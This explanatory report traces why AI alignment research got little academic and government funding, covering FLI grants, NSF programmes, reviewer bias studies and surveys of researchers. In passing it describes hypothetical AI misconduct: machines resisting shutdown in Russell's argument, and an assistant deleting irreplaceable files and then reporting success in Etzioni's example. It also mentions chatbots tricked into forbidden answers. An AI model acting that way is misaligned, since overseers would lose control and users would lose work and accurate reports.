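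Paul Christiano took on the alignment problem more directly, proposing an AI system that does what its operator would have done if consulted. Requiring a person to approve every decision would be safe but slow, while an unsupervised system might pursue the wrong goal very efficiently. Christiano's approach could fail if the system predicted the operator's decisions incorrectly, or if the task was too complicated for the operator to judge without help.

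The institute had warned applicants against "fishing for money" by recasting their usual research to fit the call. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried that grantees were doing this and carrying on with work they would have done anyway. It had also thought from the start that some winners could have found money elsewhere, though it was far from clear that most could have. Francesca Rossi, a grantee and president of a leading international AI conference, said in the funder's own press release that the programme filled a gap in international funding. Open Philanthropy's account is more sceptical, but it is consistent with her claim for many of the projects.

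### The 2018 round

The institute's second round was smaller, with ten grants totalling $2 million, half of what it had held back in 2015 (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The grants ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. All ten lead researchers were at universities, whereas the first round had also funded organisations outside academia, such as MIRI.

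This time applicants had to address artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at every cognitive task, or explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe. The Future of Life Institute explained in the call that it chose this focus because many of the research groups and possible funders that had entered AI safety since 2015 concentrated on near-term problems, and the long-term ones still had few resources. Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received $276,000 for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 to develop systems that learn people's preferences and can work with them safely.

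### Did the grantees stay in the field?

After a year and a half, the institute credited the first round with 43 peer-reviewed papers, little more than one per project, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. These counts can't show whether anyone kept working on the subject after the money ended.

Open Philanthropy tried to judge the projects themselves. Dewey, by then its program officer for AI risk, picked out four as particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. Together these make up about a third of the 37. Eight grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would quite likely have done something similar anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these ratings, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth, and he had helped to administer the programme.

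Two of the 2015 grantees won grants again in 2018. Evans received $225,000, and Stefano Ermon at Stanford received $100,000. Ermon's 2015 project aimed to give AI systems ways to reason about probabilities with guaranteed accuracy, which would have fitted into ordinary computer science. His 2018 project was on value alignment and on inferring the goals of several agents from their behaviour. So at least one mainstream academic seems to have moved closer to alignment after the first grant. The other 35 grantees may have stayed in the field too, since the second round had only ten places and excluded much of what the first had funded.

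The open letter may have had more influence than some of the grants. Open Philanthropy understood that it was partly because of the letter that an NSF program director had contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and 2015 grantee. Russell then pressed for wording similar to the institute's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves.

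## Why did government agencies offer so little before 2023?

In October 2016 the White House released the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, prepared by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. The plan lists "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the areas needing additional investment, but NSF didn't post a call for proposals devoted to AI safety until February 2023.

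### What the White House wrote in 2016

The fourth of the plan's seven strategies covers safety and security. It briefly describes the alignment problem, in which the goals that programmers give a system may not match what they intended, because human goals are hard to translate into instructions for a computer.

The strategy ends with a paragraph on AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software. It asks for research on four things:

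- systems that check whether their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for inferring what users value
- sets of values that a system could not lose by modifying itself

Less than two years after the Puerto Rico conference, a federal plan included a footnote citing the research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

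However, the plan only set priorities and left the detailed roadmaps for later. A second White House report, published the same month, gave agencies little reason to hurry. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the main passage, in which a federal technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The committee expected general AI to be at least decades away, and argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, while investing in some research on longer-term capabilities.

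An agency that accepted this argument would fund robustness and verification, expect the benefits to carry over to more advanced systems, and see no need for a separate alignment programme. Leech made a similar assumption in 2020 when he counted academics' contribution to safety, and Shlegeris disputed it. If little of the work carries over, the committee's policy would leave the long-term problem mostly unfunded.

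The officials had heard a range of views. They held a workshop on safety and control in June 2016 and asked the public for comments. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford suggested four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting human interruption. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wrote that public funding could help researchers start early on systems that learn what their users want. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association for AI, wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, but added that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding the technology. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials to avoid alarming language about a risk it considered entirely speculative.

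So safety engineering had much wider support than research on the long-term problem, and the two documents reflect this fairly well. MIRI, which cared mainly about the long term, still called the result very promising.

The plan gave priority for federal money to areas that industry was unlikely to address. This should have favoured alignment, because in 2016 few companies had a commercial reason to study how to confine a self-modifying program. In March 2022, GCRI, a research institute concerned with global catastrophes, was still telling the White House that value alignment was an important open research area (GCRI, 2022).

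Some of the people most worried about AI weren't sure they wanted government funding. They feared that agencies would fund many papers that missed the point, making the field look less serious, or would even fund dangerous research. It is hard to tell how common this view was, but it may have reduced the pressure on agencies to fund alignment work.

### The programmes that opened instead

Agencies did create new programmes for making AI more trustworthy during these years. DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways to guarantee the safety of vehicles and other machines that keep learning after they enter service. In 2019 NSF and Amazon started Fairness in AI, and each promised $10 million over three years. In 2020 the UK's national research funder began a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, and the European Union began funding TAILOR, a network of research groups working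 on the foundations of trustworthy AI.

| Programme | Funder | Start | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | NSF and Amazon | 2019 | $20 million |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | UK Research and Innovation | 2020 | £33 million |
| TAILOR | European Union | 2020 | €12 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $20 million |
| Seven new AI institutes | NSF and partners | 2023 | $140 million |

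The sums are not strictly comparable. TAILOR was a single network, while an academic anywhere in the United States could apply to Fairness in AI. The seven institutes also cover much besides safety, and NSF lists climate change, education, public health and the brain among their subjects. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that one of the seven works exclusively on trustworthy AI. NSF and its partners spent an average of $20 million on each institute, about as much as on the whole of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

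Money was therefore available for new AI subjects, including some that had barely existed ten years earlier. But officials could already see the problems that research on fairness and autonomous vehicles addressed. Lenders and courts were using biased software, and cars with self-driving features were on the road. Alignment researchers, by contrast, had to ask for money to prevent failures in systems that nobody had built yet.

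NSF was also willing to open a call on a new subject when an outside partner paid part of the cost. Amazon paid for half of the Fairness in AI programme, and Open Philanthropy later paid for a quarter of the safety programme. Open Philanthropy was already making grants in AI safety in 2015, so a partnership might have been possible some years before 2023. But nobody has shown that NSF would have agreed, and public interest in AI was much lower then. Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division responsible for AI, told Federal News Network that the agency was trying to "respond to the moment" after products such as ChatGPT had caught the public's attention.

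FAS also found that in its budget request for 2024, NSF made trustworthy AI its main goal for the field, whereas in earlier years it had stressed laying the groundwork for future advances in many areas. NSF describes itself as the primary federal investor in AI research outside defence, so its priorities strongly affected what American academics could propose.

### Presenting alignment as something else

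Academics could also apply to NSF's general programmes, which are open to any good idea within their scope. Littman named three in his own division. Robust Intelligence covers the core algorithms of AI and their limits, Human-Centered Computing covers systems that interact well with people, and a third covers the use of real-world data.

Researchers can fit many alignment questions into one of these fields by changing the vocabulary. They can describe a project on how a machine could learn what people want as human-robot interaction if the machine is a robot arm that hands tools to a worker. They can present a project on whether a system will keep pursuing the right goal in unfamiliar surroundings as research on robustness under distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the world). A project on ruling out harmful actions can go to a verification panel.

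One example is *Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation*, an award to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Illinois. Any specialist in verification would recognise the title as ordinary work. But according to NSF's published summary, one of the project's aims is to "align AI systems with human values and societal norms".

Another example is *Transfer Q Star: Principled Decoding for LLM Alignment*, a poster by Mengdi Wang of Princeton on aligning large language models. It appears on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. Most of the other posters in the list are about traffic, power supplies, drones and farming, and all of them, including Wang's, have a federal award number. The list doesn't show what was in the original proposal. Wang may have planned the alignment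 work from the start, or the project may have moved towards it after the award.

Both examples date from 2023 or later, when alignment was already more respectable. They show that the method worked, but not how many academics used it earlier. The practice leaves few traces, because a successful applicant's grant and papers are both on robustness.

Presenting the work in this way also changes what a professor can study. The project needs an existing system, a measurable property and an experiment that the researchers can finish in about three years. Research on preference learning for a robot arm can meet these conditions. Professors have much more trouble finding an acceptable description for a study of whether a future system might hide its intentions from its testers, or of what it would mean for a machine to accept correction. Philosophers had even fewer options, because they could not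 call their work verification.

A grant on one topic can't pay for a student working on a distant one, so programmes on adjacent topics funded only part of alignment research, mostly the part that other engineers already wanted.

### A call for safety research

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call followed about a year of negotiation. Open Philanthropy's $5 million contribution was a good deal for a private donor, since each dollar brought three federal dollars into the field.

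In return, Open Philanthropy gave up any say over who received the money. Under the National Science Foundation's rules, it could observe NSF's review and read the unsigned reports, but its employees could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. These rules protected applicants from a possible conflict of interest, but they also left the choice of projects to NSF's reviewers and staff, who had no particular reason to share the donor's interest in catastrophic risk.

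Applicants could propose foundation projects of up to $800,000 over three years or synergy projects of up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make nine awards after each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. It placed no special limit on overhead, so universities could charge their usual federal rates. If a student costs about $95,000 a year including government overhead, as estimated earlier, $800,000 would support nearly three students for three years if the professor spent it on nothing else. The 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute, at around $160,000 each, could barely support one student for two years.

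NSF set demanding requirements. Every proposal had to state in plain English what "end-to-end" safety meant for the system it studied, and define it precisely enough for mathematical proof or rigorous testing. It also had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, provide a technique for measuring how far the system met the definition, and explain how the researchers would check that the technique worked. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on a real system. If a proposal lacked a required section, NSF returned it without review.

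These conditions suit a robot well. A team building a warehouse robot that must never come within half a metre of a person can write that rule as an inequality, state its assumptions about lighting and walking speed, and then try to prove or test that the robot obeys. But nobody knows how to write a precise requirement that an AI assistant do what its user really wants, and that difficulty is a large part of the alignment problem. Researchers proposing to work on how to define that goal would struggle to explain in advance how they would verify that a system had achieved it.

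Littman gave Federal News Network a similar description of the programme, saying that NSF wanted to apply the safety principles that engineers use for bridges and aeroplanes to software that keeps changing as it receives new data. But engineers generally know what a bridge is supposed to do, whereas working out what an AI system should do is part of the alignment problem.

The call did leave some room for alignment. It invited methods for looking inside a trained model and finding unexpected behaviour that outside testing would miss, which covers much of interpretability. It also accepted work on foundational systems that others might later adapt for many purposes, a description that fits language models. It ruled out projects that made a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, so making a classifier more accurate would not qualify on its own.

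The ban on work against adversaries had larger effects. In 2023 many of the visible failures of chatbots came from users who tricked them into giving forbidden answers. NSF would have considered a project to stop this out of scope, because it would count as securing a system against an adversary. Adversarial robustness had been the largest topic in the safety literature until the previous year, so a good share of the academics with a record in safety had to propose something else. They could still apply to NSF's security programmes. NSF may have excluded the work to avoid overlap with those programmes, but it gave no reason in the call.

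### The first 11 projects

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October, giving a total of $10.9 million to 11 projects, two more than planned. The agency's summaries make it possible to classify the projects roughly by subject.

| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
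| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |
| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |

Some projects could go in more than one row. The Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, also involves robotics specialists, for example. But on any reasonable sorting, more than half of the projects concern physical machines.

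Virginia's project is typical. The researchers planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then correct the software so it would not fail the same way again. The Nebraska and Augusta team studied how to assess autonomous systems in unfamiliar places, and the abstract of Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians as examples of the hazards. These projects are worthwhile, and a few of their methods may well prove useful for other kinds of AI, but a transport or robotics programme could also have funded them.

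Harvard's project was the closest to alignment. It aimed to produce mathematical assurances that generative systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, and its title, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, was the only one of the 11 to mention the long term. Harvard's award and the one to UCLA and Illinois were the only two for the type of system that most alignment researchers were then worried about. If both were of average size, they totalled about $2 million, the same amount that the Future of Life Institute had given out in its whole 2018 round.

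The winners interpreted "end-to-end" differently. In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), Nikolai Matni, who led the joint project between Pennsylvania and Berkeley, said that some people would use the phrase for a guarantee covering a whole system instead of its separate parts. His team applied it to the whole process of designing a system and putting it to use. They planned to train a four-legged robot for search and rescue, expose it to unexpected conditions outdoors, and use what it learned there to improve the next design. A slip on a patch of oil, for example, would be much more informative than a step on flat ground.

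NSF evidently accepted this looser reading, so the requirement was less rigid than the call's text suggests. Matni's approach also relies on learning from failures, which is where robot safety and long-term alignment differ. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," he said, because each loss would help make the next robot safer. People who worry about existential risk doubt that anyone could learn from mistakes this way if the system were powerful enough to do permanent damage the first time.

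It isn't clear why projects on machines did so well. NSF's announcement doesn't give the number of applicants or list the unsuccessful proposals, and Littman told Federal News Network only that the agency had received some proposals that seemed really fantastic. The reviewers may have preferred robotics, or specialists in robotics and control may have submitted most of the proposals. The second explanation is at least plausible, because these groups already knew how to write a safety specification. The deadline also fell only six months after the release of ChatGPT, and few academics outside language processing would have had a project on language models ready.

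### The second round and after

There is much less information about the January 2024 deadline. At least three awards appear to have come from it, since none of them is among the first 11:

- Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reported in September of that year.
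- A project involving George Mason University covers the testing and repair of software for autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. CPS-VO gives its dates as October 2024 to September 2027.
- Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech received $400,000 to combine two approaches to machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine on course, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.

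Three awards are too few to show a trend, and NSF had planned for nine. Still, one concerns large general-purpose models and the other two concern control and vehicles, much the same mixture as before.

The programme had only those two deadlines. By May 2026 the National Science Foundation listed it as archived, so academics could no longer apply. Researchers who won grants in the second round may still have money until 2027 or 2028, depending on project size.

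Other federal money goes to research on the reliability of language models. DARPA, for example, awarded $1.8 million to a team from the University of Maryland and New York University for research that could help guarantee robustness and accuracy (University of Maryland, *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*). This work is also only adjacent to alignment, since it could interest a defence agency that wanted to use the models as well as a researcher who feared them. The UK government took a different course with its dedicated Alignment Project.

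### Do reviewers mark down unfamiliar subjects?

If academics could have won money for alignment in general competitions, the lack of calls for alignment proposals doesn't fully explain the shortage. Many people believe they couldn't because reviewers prefer familiar subjects. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't check how panels treated alignment proposals. The available evidence, described below, comes from studies of other fields.

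The best experiment is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016). Officials normally pick reviewers to suit each proposal, which makes it hard to separate a reviewer's bias from the quality of the idea. The researchers avoided this by assigning proposals to reviewers at random in a real medical grant competition. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals, giving 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by checking whether it combined medical subject terms that had not appeared together in earlier publications.

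Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but also to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. A panel of computer vision researchers might therefore mark an alignment proposal down for being new, but be less critical of it than of a computer vision proposal because it is further from their expertise.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health favoured work in their own area. Working in the same area as a more influential committee member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 2.2%. This bias would disadvantage a new field, which has few senior people on committees, but the effect is small, since it would raise a 20% chance of funding to only about 20.4%. Li also found that reviewers were better at judging quality in their own area, and that this benefit slightly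 outweighed the bias.

Alignment projects often combine computer science with philosophy, economics or psychology, and there is stronger evidence that such combinations are at a disadvantage. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main scheme for basic research over five years. Its measure of interdisciplinarity took account of how evenly a proposal drew on different fields and how far apart those fields were. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, even after allowing for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

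The Australian data cover many proposals, including rejected ones, which most studies of grants lack. However, the data are observational, so it is uncertain why proposals that covered two disciplines did worse. Reviewers may be unfair to work outside their own discipline. It may also be harder to write a good proposal covering two disciplines in the same number of pages.

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern at journals, with no penalty for novelty. The study examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics, and measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in a paper's references were. Papers in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Papers that relied mostly on conventional combinations were also more likely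 to be accepted, by 16.3 points.

Novelty may well be riskier in a grant proposal than in a journal submission, because a journal reviewer sees finished results while a grant reviewer has to trust that the project will work. The journals favoured new ideas that were firmly connected to an existing literature. That could matter for alignment, because an alignment researcher in 2016 had very little literature to connect to, and much of what existed was on websites or in reports from organisations outside universities.

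These studies suggest that reviewers probably penalized alignment proposals, though probably not enough to keep the subject from being funded. If reviewers' doubts had reduced a proposal's chance of funding by a third, it would have fallen from 21%, NSF's 2015 success rate for computer science, to 14%. That is still slightly above the 12% of applications that succeeded at the Future of Life Institute that year.

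But each NSF application took far more work than the institute's one-page summary, so even a moderate penalty, or just the expectation of one, would be a good reason to submit the robustness version instead.

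## Why did many AI researchers doubt that the subject was legitimate?

Funders choose reviewers from the same research community as the applicants, so an alignment proposal's chances depended partly on what ordinary AI researchers thought of the subject. In the mid-2010s some of the best-known researchers called it premature or even harmful. They included Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They were mostly responding to warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the newspapers, but their arguments also apply to alignment research.

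### Too early to worry

Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, in early 2015, he said that if people colonise Mars, overpopulation there might be killing them in a few hundred years, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He thought some AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

Ng based his doubts on the state of the technology. Almost all the commercial value of AI came from supervised learning, in which people label examples and a program learns to match new inputs to the labels. He told Fortune (2015) that this was a very narrow kind of learning, and that researchers hadn't yet found the right ideas for the other kinds.

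Etzioni agreed that the field was at an early stage. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying that the best programs could not read elementary school textbooks or pass science tests for nine-year-olds. He also argued that people confuse intelligence with autonomy. Etzioni's lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017) gave the example of AlphaGo, which had beaten a world champion at the board game Go but could not decide to play a different game. Computer viruses, by contrast, have no intelligence but are dangerous because they copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help.

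Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, became the best-known academic to answer these arguments. In October 2019, Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, pointed out that the right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive:

latest safe start = arrival date − time needed to prepare

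If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. With AI, nobody knows when the danger will arrive or how long it will take to prepare, so a distant arrival date doesn't show that there is time to spare. Russell also thought it was misleading to compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily on making AI more capable.

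Some of the people calling for early research expected advanced AI later than most experts did. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued for starting early because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

Russell replied that designers don't have to add autonomy deliberately. A machine that pursues almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. This argument is weaker for a program whose objective is to win one game than for systems that act over long periods, and in 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would build many such systems. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which has probably weakened Etzioni's argument more than anything his critics wrote.

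Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs, which, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. The post objected that building reliable driverless cars and AI doctors would already require solving limited versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not work for much more capable systems.

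### Nothing to study yet

Ng also had a more practical objection. He told Splinter that evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". This objection is harder for a grant applicant to answer, because a proposal has to describe what the researchers will do. A reviewer could accept everything Russell said about timing and still see no workable method. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, but in 2015 nobody knew what kind of program an advanced AI would be.

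Russell's article doesn't answer this directly, but it identifies something researchers could study at the time, which he called the standard model of AI. In this model, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it even if they have left out something they care about. Russell wanted researchers to replace the model, and they could work on that without having a superintelligent machine.

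In his own lecture, Etzioni imagined asking an assistant to reduce his hard drive usage. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, then a funding proposal and every copy of it, and reports that it has saved a lot of space. Etzioni used the story to show that machines lack common sense. It is also a good example of an alignment failure, and a student could have built a simple version of it in 2017.

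Some safety researchers now concede part of Ng's point. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, defended MIRI's early theoretical work. He said theory was the best anyone could do before capable general-purpose models existed, and that experiments had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. Another interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thought the purely theoretical projects of the past hadn't worked very well.

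So Ng was right about only part of the subject. The academic methods Leech cited for learning from human judgements already existed by 2014, but someone who wanted to study how an AI system might deceive its overseers had much less to work with.

### Alarm as a danger to AI research

Many researchers also thought that talk of catastrophe could damage the field. Etzioni warned in 2014 that unjustified fears might lead people to restrict AI and lose advances that would save lives. He later gave the examples of driverless cars, which could reduce the more than 30,000 road deaths a year in the United States, and software that catches doctors' mistakes.

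AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) took a similar position. AI100 is a long-running study at Stanford, and its first panel included Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear, the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder safety work. The panel wanted more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. ITIF (2016), a technology policy think tank, urged governments to do everything they could to speed AI up, and worried that popular myths would undermine progress.

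Ng made the most direct claim about money. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he said that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He didn't say which resources he meant. The whole field spent about $3.3 million in 2015, by Farquhar's count, described earlier, so the amount misallocated can't have been large.

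Russell answered by comparing AI to nuclear power. Engineers who study meltdowns aren't against electricity, he argued, and accidents harmed the industry far more than warnings had. Between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. One line in the AI100 report particularly surprised him. It said that superhuman robots were probably not possible, and he said the panel gave no evidence for this. He suspected that researchers were defending their field against what felt like an attack.

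The argument was partly about press coverage. In 2016, Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* accused Etzioni of attacking the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom personally instead of answering his book *Superintelligence*. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented the book, and said that the White House's report on AI had somewhat eased his concern about this.

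Few of these statements called for safety research to stop. Ng told Fortune (2016) that he didn't mind other people forming committees to study the risk, as long as he didn't have to join one. Etzioni wanted governments to regulate uses of AI but leave research alone, and he supported a reliable off switch for every system. Russell thought that a sufficiently capable machine would work out how to stop anyone from using its off switch, so building a switch that worked would itself be an alignment problem.

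Some leading researchers disagreed with the sceptics. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one list of doubters with a list of full professors and senior industry scientists who had expressed concern, and many others had signed the open letter of 2015. In January 2020, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* treated Russell's new book on AI safety as proof that top scientists now considered the subject worth writing about.

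### The objection from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, who study problems such as biased software and surveillance, objected instead that speculation about superintelligence took money and attention away from people whom AI was already harming. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a well-known reply, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that the institute had ignored the harms of existing systems, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Unlike Ng, they thought AI needed urgent regulation.

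Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told *Big Picture AI Safety* that safety researchers and ethicists usually want the same things, such as independent audits and tests before release. He added that preventing a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of methods for aligning it. But two of the 17 interviewees thought that safety researchers had dismissed the ethicists too quickly, on the ground that extinction matters infinitely more than anything else.

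The claim about attention is hard to test, but the evidence from US government grants is against the claim about money. NSF and Amazon opened their $20 million fairness programme in 2019, four years before NSF opened a safety programme of the same size. Private donors spent far more on existential risk, but most gave because of that risk and might not have funded research on biased software instead.

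### How common was the doubt?

Etzioni carried out one of the first surveys himself. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association for AI sent a single question to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, and 80 (41%) answered. The association gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

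| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni asked fellows when they expected superintelligence. He treated any answer of more than 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had never asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually. Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied to it gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

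Neither survey covered research priorities, but in three larger surveys AI Impacts and its collaborators asked authors at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the current level. The five possible answers ranged from "much less" to "much more".

| Year | Answers | Response rate | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 48% |
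| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

The surveys defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone who only wanted more research on interpretability or verification could answer "more". Response rates were also low, and people already interested in the future of AI may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents to the 2016 survey were also asked about Russell's argument about machines that pursue the wrong objective. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60% thought that working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Most respondents were therefore closer to Ng's view on timing than to the view that the whole subject was nonsense.

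In mid-2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Their main results cover the 327 of 480 respondents who had recently published in the field, about 5% of the group they wanted to reach. Of these, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field.

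### The Gates interviews

Surveys like these can't show why researchers doubted the arguments or what might have persuaded them to work on alignment. Vael Gates asked about both in 40-to-60-minute interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked only in academia. The interviewees had a median age of about 30 and included 38 doctoral students but only about 15 professors, so most weren't yet in a position to lead a grant.

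About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Three-quarters said at some point that people would eventually build very general AI that could replace all current human jobs, though many of them expected it to take more than 50 years.

Gates then asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The second argument was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

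| Argument | Called it valid at some point | Never called it valid | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will miss their designers' intentions | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Systems will resist being shut down | 55 | 36 | 6 |

The count favors the arguments, because it includes anyone who called an argument "valid" at any point in the conversation. On the first argument, 58 people said "invalid" at some point, so at least 18 gave both answers.

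The objections were mostly about engineering. Some researchers expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or to catch failures in testing. Others thought nobody would choose such a badly designed objective, that people would monitor the system, or that alignment didn't need to be perfect. A few pointed out that humans aren't aligned with one another either. Seventeen researchers thought people misusing AI was the bigger problem.

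Unfamiliarity with AI alignment may have mattered more than rejection of its arguments. Over half of the people who hadn't heard of AI alignment (30 of them) thought the first argument was valid once Gates had explained it, though it may be easier to agree with an enthusiastic interviewer than with a stranger's grant proposal. The researchers who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and had more influential publication records on average, which makes it harder to attribute interest in alignment to people on the edge of the field.

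Only 55 researchers said whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested and three were already doing it. Almost all of the interested researchers said they would need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said the problem wasn't theirs to address, because they had other skills and priorities. Some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems first.

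Believing the argument made little difference to whether researchers were interested in alignment. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, about 32% of those who had called the first argument valid were interested in alignment or already working on it, compared with 31% of the others. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates suggests that many researchers took the question to be whether they were free to add a related project to their existing work. If so, they needed a concrete problem close to their speciality much more than another philosophical argument.

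Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 researchers who hadn't already agreed to share their transcripts, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment, which Gates found strange.

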